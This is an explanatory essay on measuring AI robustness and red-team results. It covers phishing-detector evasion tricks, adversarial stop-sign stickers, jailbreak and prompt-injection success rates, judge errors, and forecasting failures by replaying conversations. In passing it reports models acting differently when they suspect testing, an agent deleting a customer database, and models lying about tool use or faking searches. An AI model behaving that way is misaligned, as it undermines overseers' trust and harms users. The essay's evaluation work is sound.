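More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on both tests but loses 14 points, while the first loses five. To decide what loss to expect, they took the 78 models with no special robustness feature and fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. They then defined

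*effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard test)*

If the curve predicts 70% for the first model and 81% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −5. Real values on ImageNetV2 were much smaller. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which Google trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

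Among the models with robustness features or extra training data, effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for effective robustness to noise, fog and similar corruptions. Knowing that a model resisted attacks unusually well for its accuracy did not help predict whether it would handle new photographs unusually well.

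Part of the reason is that there was little to predict. Even the best of the highly accurate models scored only about two points above the curve on ImageNetV2. Among the ordinary models, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and predicted it well on three other natural shifts. This may be the more useful result for a bank choosing among ordinary digit readers, because plain accuracy on well-labelled cheques is likely to rank them well on other cheques of a similar kind.

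Adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images so that they resist attacks, had mixed results. In one kind of test, a model had to classify the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames in a video. On two video collections, adversarially trained models scored above the curve by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy, so the curve predicted low scores for them. Compared with the same type of network (ResNet-50) trained normally, they were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames of the first collection and 0.7 points less accurate on those of the second.

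Adversarially trained models did better on a collection of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects, where one scored 22.7 points above the curve and 5.7 points above its normally trained counterpart. So whether adversarial training helps with natural variation depends on the kind of variation, and the bank would have to test it on cheques.

ImageNet-A, another of the natural shifts, consists of unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Selecting photographs this way exaggerated the differences between models whose accuracy was close to ResNet-50's. A collection of one model's mistakes can therefore help find weaknesses but still give a distorted picture of how often other models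 fail.

All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the correlation of −0.05 may not hold for current vision-language models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web, had much higher effective robustness on several natural shifts, although pixel changes too small to notice still fool it easily. This also suggests that a model can be robust to natural shifts without being robust to adversarial inputs. New photographs are also a proxy. They are closer to ordinary use than attacked images, but they are a labelled test set, not a record of failures in a working system.

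### What attackers do to phishing pages

For deliberate failures, the bank needs to know how often people attack and whether they use the methods that researchers test. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by the kind of adversarial input that researchers make. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise pages that imitate a company's website to steal passwords or other private data.

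In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and published 100 pages that seemed designed to evade the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints their count of the apparent tricks. On 25 pages the attacker had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 the logo was blurry, and 16 left out the name altogether. Some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades.

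This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. As Yuan and colleagues point out, only the attacker could confirm why a logo was blurry, and it may just be a bad copy. Nobody outside the company could check whether the blur caused the detector's uncertainty, because they had no access to the detector. The sample also included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page that a gradient attack had changed until the detector was confident it was harmless. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites them for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks.

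They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their own expertise. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Researchers usually measure what an attack requires by counting queries, which favors the winners, but a criminal who values time might prefer the third-placed team's attack. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

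In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors on a much larger collection, 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. Many of the failures needed no sophisticated attack. Attackers got past the detectors by removing a logo, changing its colours or writing "facebook" in capitals, for example. Some also exploited how a detector works, such as by leaving out the login form it looks for.

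Many of the missed pages may have involved no trick. One detector, Phishpedia, compares logos on a page with a stored list of brands. Even with an updated list, it caught 88% of the pages that imitated listed brands but only 31% of those that imitated unlisted ones, a figure that follows from the totals Ji and colleagues report. Pages imitating unlisted brands made up about 72% of all the pages it missed. The shares on the open web would differ, because the collection includes at most 1,000 pages from each group of similar ones. An incomplete list is an ordinary fault, and a tester who only made tiny changes to the listed logos would not find it.

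An attacker who fools the detector still has to fool a person. Yuan and colleagues altered phishing pages in four ways that got past a detector they had built, and showed pages to 470 people in two studies. Three of the changes, such as a new background image, left the pages about as convincing as unaltered phishing pages, but the fourth, adding typing errors, made people more suspicious. The real phishing pages from the security company were also easier to spot than ordinary ones. A success rate measured only on the detector can therefore overstate how often an attack does harm.

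### What practitioners have seen

People who build AI systems for a living might know about attacks that never reach the news. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 of them for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but they described few attacks on machine learning.

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
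| Misleading a working model | 3 |
| Corrupting its training data | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary security problem | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

In one of the three cases in which someone misled a working model, people spammed a system to improve their job search. In the other two, self-driving cars misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In one of the cases of corrupted data, workers who feared that automation would replace them had stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Elsewhere in the survey, a respondent described users who attacked a spam filter by guesswork, trying different comments to learn what it would catch and then sharing the results.

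Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). They found that all six of the attacks researchers study most are possible in practice. But researchers often assume that an attacker can send a model far more queries, or alter far more of its training data, than practitioners' systems allow.

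The bank can't estimate its *p* from either survey. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the answers may not represent the industry. The respondents' reports of attacks also lack exposure figures and leave out any attacks they didn't notice.

### Stickers on stop signs

Researchers can use traffic signs to test published attacks on products that people use. Researchers have designed stickers that make a model overlook a stop sign, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early success against a commercial car's sign recognition. But evidence from one car doesn't show whether such attacks work on others.

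In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands. The code for earlier attacks wasn't public, so they rebuilt three of them from the papers with advice from the original researchers. Carmakers keep their recognition models secret, so Wang and colleagues designed each sticker to fool one of two publicly available models, hoping it would also fool the car. They tested five combinations of car and sign (a stop sign or a 25 mph limit), each with three attacks and two public models, for a total of 30 set-ups. In each set-up, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs every time.

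In 28 of the 30 set-ups the attack never worked, and in the other two it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attack wasn't designed for.

| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Success on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |

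The attack with the highest published success rate never worked on these cars, while the one with the lowest sometimes did. The published rates therefore didn't predict even how the three attacks would rank on these cars, though three attacks are too few to show a general pattern.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if it had been visible for only a second and then hidden for a minute. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. Suppose there are ten such moments, and the attack has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others. The chance that it hides the sign for the whole approach is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making a false sign appear is easier, because the attack has to work only once. An attack with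 a 10% chance of working at each of the ten moments has about a 65% chance of working at least once. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the success rates of some published attacks that hide signs fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Both attacks involved the stop sign, and the same car recognised the attacked speed-limit sign every time. The difference may lie in the recognition models, which outsiders can't inspect.

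The 6.67% also isn't the chance that a car will miss a stop sign in traffic, since nearly all signs have no adversarial sticker, or the chance that a determined vandal would succeed, since someone who learned which set-up works could use it every time. For the maker of the vulnerable car, the two successes matter more than the average, and Wang and colleagues reported them to the company. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports a similar gap for cloud image services. Research papers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but attacks were less effective against the commercial services.

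### When is robustness worth the price?

Making a model robust usually reduces its accuracy, so a company has to weigh the attacks that robustness might prevent against the ordinary errors it will add. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models.

They compare two models. The normal model has accuracy *A* and falls for every attack. The robust model is less accurate by an amount *z*, but an attacked input is no more likely to fool it than any other. If every error costs the same, the two models have equal costs when

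*z = A × p*

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. The adversarially trained networks that did worse on video frames had lost 8.5 points of accuracy. If a robust digit reader lost as much, about 9% of cheques would have to be attacks for it to be worth using.

This comparison favors the robust model in some ways. Real attacks often fail against normal models, and some succeed against robust ones. The comparison also omits the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times as high for a robust model.

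The assumption of equal costs works in the other direction, as they acknowledge. A customer whose cheque the bank misreads by accident will usually help put it right, but a fraudster disappears with the money. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, their comparison gives

*largest acceptable loss of accuracy = k × p × A ÷ (1 − p + k × p)*

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
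|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 0.01 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |

The answer depends heavily on *p* and on how much a fraud costs. Raff and colleagues estimate the likelihood of different attacks by judgement, because current evidence doesn't allow anything better, so the formula is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for settling the question.

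They support their judgement with eight cases, drawn mainly from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. They argue that a cheaper measure would have reduced the risk in most of these cases. In China, for example, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser.

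The main exception was Cylance, whose antivirus software used machine learning. Outsiders could study the product and find pieces of text that the model associated with harmless programs. Adding this text to malicious files made them look harmless to the model. Anyone could obtain the software, so the company couldn't solve the problem by restricting access. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies.

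Their list of cases excludes attacks by people working without machine learning, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That makes sense in a paper about automated attacks, but the phishing evidence suggests that real attackers often work by hand, so the list can't show how often attackers try to fool models.

Raff and colleagues name banks and other financial institutions among those at special risk, along with governments and companies whose models many other products rely on. They advise these organisations to find their riskiest models, make those more robust, and change the procedures around them.

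### Attacks that nobody notices

Critics can reply that a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that there are none. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models. If a bank pays out $7,000 on a cheque for $1,000, it may discover the mistake when the customer complains and record it as a misread digit, because a planned error can look the same as an accidental one.

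The slogan about gradients also covers only one way of making an adversarial input. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work best. Real attackers might find the same weaknesses without computing a gradient.

Attackers also adapt. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker chooses the easiest method that achieves the goal. This explains why few would bother with gradients while a blurry logo is enough, but it also implies that some will start once defenders block the easier methods. Raff and colleagues concede that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option if a company improves only its other security. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, before attackers could ask a capable coding agent to write the attack for them, so the easiest method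 may already have changed.

So the bank can't look up *p* as a fixed value, because more fraudsters will alter cheques if they learn that its reader misreads an altered 1 as a 7. A robustness test can give useful warning of such an attack even if nobody has tried it yet, provided the tester makes only changes that a fraudster could make.

Raff and colleagues recommend an audit that would give the bank its own data. Experts carefully check a random sample of the model's outputs, whether or not anything looks wrong. If they examine 3,000 cheques and find none that someone altered to fool the model, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than one cheque in 1,000 has been altered this way (the bound is three divided by the number checked). This assumes that the experts would recognise an altered cheque.

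But that limit would still allow nearly 1,000 frauds in a million cheques. To bring it down to one in 100,000, the experts would have to check 300,000 cheques and find no frauds. The bank will learn more about rare but expensive attacks by paying someone to attack the cheque reader.

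## What does a red-team result prove about a language model?

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find its failures. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) describe red teaming as asking what an organisation did, or neglected to do, that could lead to failure under real conditions. They criticise AI red teams for looking mostly for flaws in the model and neglecting the people and systems around it.

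Many red teams also report an attack success rate. Companies and researchers use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger than another.

### How testers produce the rate

Suppose the bank wants a language model to answer customers' questions, and hires testers to see whether a fraudster could talk it into helping. The testers need four things:

1. A set of requests that the model should refuse, such as a request for a convincing fake message from the bank.
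2. One or more attempts at each request. The testers can send it as it stands, disguise it, or change the model's settings.
3. A judge that decides whether each answer counts as a success. This is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive.
4. A rule for combining the attempts. Often, a single success is enough for the whole request to count.

The attack success rate is the number of requests that count as successes divided by the total number of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate usually measures the share of goals that the attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that succeed.

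When a red team's attack success rate is treated as an estimate of a probability, the threat model defines which probability. It states what behaviour counts as a failure, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what attackers know and can do. For example, one threat model might describe a fraudster who has a chat window and 20 tries before the bank closes his account, and another might describe a researcher who has a copy of the model and a month to work on it.

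Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates can support a claim about safety if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one fails this condition, however carefully both are measured. The second, measurement validity, means that each rate is a good estimate of its underlying probability. They find that published comparisons often fail one or the other.

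### More attempts, higher rate

If every attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

The table applies this to two invented models and 100 requests. Model A has a 1% chance of complying each time it receives any one of the requests. Model B always complies with one of them and never with the other 99.

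| Attempts at each request | Expected rate for Model A | Expected rate for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

Model A does not change between the rows. The two models also look identical after one attempt, even though an attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything out of Model A but only one thing out of Model B.

The last row matches a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. In it, researchers tried two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for an established rival. For their own attack, they generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but for the rival they generated only one answer. Their attack may be better, but the two rates can't show that because the attacks were tested differently.

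Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. A single attempt had succeeded for 31% of them in an earlier study. The best of the 17 attacks in that study reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new attack should first show that it beats sending the same request 50 times.

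Real models fall between A and B. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If every attempt had that chance, the formula would predict a success rate of about 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The actual rate after 200 was 78.6%, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting the chance of success vary between requests.

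*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the usual rule requires just one success. If an attack works half the time, ten attempts give a rate of 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under the stricter one. The stricter rule shows whether an attack is reliable, while the usual rule suits cases where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### One model, many rates

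The system card Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 gives several rates for that one model on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The table is based on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
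| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing, with extra safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

For operating a computer, someone could report either 0.07% or 14% from the same 2,800 attempts, and both would be correct.

The choice of attacker changes which model looks safer. The older coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

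The figures for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, because a filter in Anthropic's products can pass risky cybersecurity requests to it. In the test with the older coding attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers attributed to Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore a fair result for the product customers use, but weak evidence about the new model. The 369 requests don't settle how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks either, because the filter chose them and may have removed the most dangerous ones.

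A measured success rate can also change because the test changes. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* quoted a 2.0% chance that an attacker would succeed against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and benchmark. In between, the published results had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan had begun testing with the filters on.

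### What counts as a success?

A success rate can be misleading even if everyone agrees on the number of attempts. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy those requests were supposed to violate. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy.

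Judges make mistakes too. If *α* is the true rate, the expected reported rate is

*reported rate = α × share of real successes the judge catches + (1 − α) × share of failed attacks it wrongly flags*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it detects 90% of the successful attacks but also counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. For the second, it detects 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, but the difference comes only from the judge's errors.

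Such errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In one study, a simple rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave it 64% and 36%, respectively.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with people's on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would therefore report about 117 successful attacks, and the worst chat model about seven. Putting one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer often changed the chat models' verdicts. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested only small models, likewise concludes that a reported success rate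 can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because each one gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. After 50 attempts per request, the reported success rate is 39%. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

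### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the judge is perfect and the bank's model refuses all 520 harmful requests that the testers send, the same number as in AdvBench, a widely used public set. Kaur calculates how much this result should reassure anyone.

Let *p₁* be a rate of compliance that the bank would consider unsafe, and *p₀* a lower rate that it would accept. A model that complies at rate *p* refuses *n* independent requests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing this probability for the unsafe rate by the same probability for the acceptable rate gives

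*likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ*

By Bayes' rule, the bank should multiply its odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

If the unsafe model fails to refuse 0.1% of requests, it has a 59% chance of refusing all 520. If the acceptable model fails to refuse 0.05%, it has a 77% chance. The unsafe model is therefore about 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to refuse every request. If the bank first thought the two were equally likely, 520 refusals should lower its estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

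| Unsafe and acceptable rates | Ratio after 520 refusals | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% | Refusals needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 138 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1,386 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | about 13,900 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | about 139,000 |

The number of refusals needed to halve the odds is roughly 0.69 ÷ (*p₁* − *p₀*), so a harm that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Even a few hundred refusals are good evidence for a failure that occurs once in 100 requests, but no existing public benchmark is nearly large enough for one that occurs once in 100,000, so developers need other evidence there.

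As with the audit of cheques, a clean test at least gives an upper limit on the failure rate. After no failures in 520 requests, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below 0.57%.

### Attacks that work on every model

The rates in Kaur's formula depend on the testers as well as the model. A skilled tester might break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If she tries the bank's model and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 refusals from a fixed set of requests to provide as much evidence.

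Suppose another tester breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 if he succeeds and 0.1 ÷ 0.1 if he fails. Both equal 1, so his result can't help the bank decide which kind of model it has, even though his attack success rate is as high as hers. An attack on the digit reader that could redraw the whole image would have the same problem, because it could turn a 7 into a 1 for any classifier.

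The stronger coding attacker in Anthropic's tests comes close to this if one counts scenarios rather than attempts. Without extra safeguards, it succeeded at least once in 36 to 40 of the 40 scenarios against every Claude model in the comparison. The share of attempts that succeeded was more informative because it ranged from 19% to 91%.

To use the formula, testers need to know how often their method works on a model they know is unsafe and on one they know is acceptable. Kaur reports that developers routinely build reference models with a known dangerous ability but almost never publish how often their tests detect it. The rate on an acceptable model is even harder to establish, because someone has to be sure that the model is acceptable.

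### When 1,100 attempts are not 1,100 trials

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but benchmark requests often come in families with similar wording. If a model refuses one member of a family, it will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction is

*effective number of requests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A tester who sends 100 messages, basing each on the reply to the one before, has carried out a single trial. Kaur thinks that counting those messages as 100 trials is the likeliest way for someone to misuse the formula.

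In Anthropic's browsing test, the upper limit on the attack success rate depends on whether repeated attempts at the same scenario count as independent. With extra safeguards, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The 95% upper limit is about 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts were independent, but about 2.7% if only the scenarios were independent. The results without those safeguards support the higher limit, because the 29 successes fell in only ten scenarios, compared with about 26 expected if they were scattered at random. Neither limit covers other kinds of attack, and the testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

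Independence can also fail because of the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often express suspicion that they are being tested than other recent Claude models do. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful whenever it detects a test, a thousand runs may all be clean for that reason, and another thousand would add little evidence.

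### Failures that need no attacker

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate isn't a failure rate in use, because it leaves out how often people attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* considers a stream of messages of which only some are harmful. If a share *h* are harmful, and each of those succeeds independently with probability *θ*, then

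*chance of at least one success in N messages = 1 − (1 − h × θ)ᴺ*

Suppose one message in 10,000 to the bank's model is harmful, and 1% of those succeed. In a million messages, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The bank has to find *h* from its own records, just as it had to find the share of altered cheques.

Public test sets are a poor guide to ordinary messages. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. The test requests may still resemble real attacks, as their makers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

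A harmless message can clearly cause an agent to fail, though the formula for a stream of messages assumes that it never does. Kumar and colleagues compared the failures in their Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of publicly disclosed cases, with InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases pair 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in what a tool returns.

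The registry divides agents and their components into 12 "surfaces", such as coding agents, browser agents and memory stores. InjecAgent's cases cover three of them: 434 cases resemble the work of office assistants, 434 that of browser agents and 186 that of coding agents. The registry also holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, and InjecAgent has no cases of that kind. The agent itself took the action in 82 of these failures, and 77 of those 82 did real harm. Replit's agent reportedly deleted a customer's database without prompting from an attacker, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still do the same.

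The figure of three in twelve depends on a generous reading. InjecAgent runs its tools in a generic test program, so a literal reading would put all 1,054 cases under one surface, agent frameworks. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so leaving out other failures isn't a fault, but a low score isn't evidence that an agent is safe in general. Testing for failures that happen without an attacker requires different cases, such as one in which a coding agent with permission to delete files meets an error halfway through a long task. Kumar and colleagues warn that the number of records of each kind shouldn't decide which cases to write first, because it reflects what people chose to publish.

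### What a single failure proves

Red teaming is easier to defend when it isn't used to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise its use for comparisons but accept that it can provide an "existence proof", an example showing that a model can behave in some undesirable way. It can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

Kaur's calculations support this. Suppose the bank only wants to know whether its model *can* reveal another customer's balance. If testers reproducibly make it do so, using a procedure that would produce such a result by mistake one time in 100, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of "it can". If the failure is rare, hundreds of refusals are only very weak evidence that it can't, because a model that can fail this way would also refuse nearly every time.

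Testers can also find a failure before it hurts anyone, as with the Copilot data leak and most of the other disclosures and demonstrations in the registry. Nobody knows how many of these weaknesses criminals would have found and used, but a developer doesn't need to know that to repair one. Waiting for incidents would give better evidence about harm in use, but it would also let the harm happen.

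A single failure proves much less about frequency. Suppose the testers get one failure in 520 requests, and the bank is choosing between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. It should expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. A true report that testers broke the model can therefore be a reason to think the model is safer, with the lower of the two failure rates.

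A single failure does not identify the underlying fault. A developer who trains the model to refuse the exact request the testers used may leave the root cause in place, so the same request in another language might still work. After the repair, the testers should therefore try new versions of the attack as well as the one they reported.

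## Do replayed user conversations predict failures better than adversarial prompts?

Suppose a bank's customers have been writing to its language model for a year, and the bank is considering switching to a newer model. A red team can't tell the bank how often the new model will fail with customers. The bank could estimate this by having the new model answer the messages customers sent last month and counting the bad answers.

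OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations in a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which it announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in detail.

### How a replay works

1. Take recent conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the users. Pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it, including the model's reply.
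2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for an automated grader. Count the replies that the grader flags, and record the rates as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

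If the grader flags 30 of 100,000 replayed replies, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. This requires no separate estimate of how often people attack, because the replayed conversations already contain attacks and ordinary messages in roughly the proportions users send them. Each replay covers only one reply, so it misses failures that depend on how the user reacts to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

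### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test was of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, to forecast how often the new model would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine involved deception and similar problems. They checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations from March 12 to 26. The table shows rates for six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

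| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something.

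For comparison, Williams and colleagues used a test set called Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes these as difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that existing models handled badly. They are adversarial only in that someone selected them to make models fail. Williams and colleagues didn't compare replays with jailbreaks or with a red team's attack success rate, so their study doesn't show whether replays predict failures better than either.

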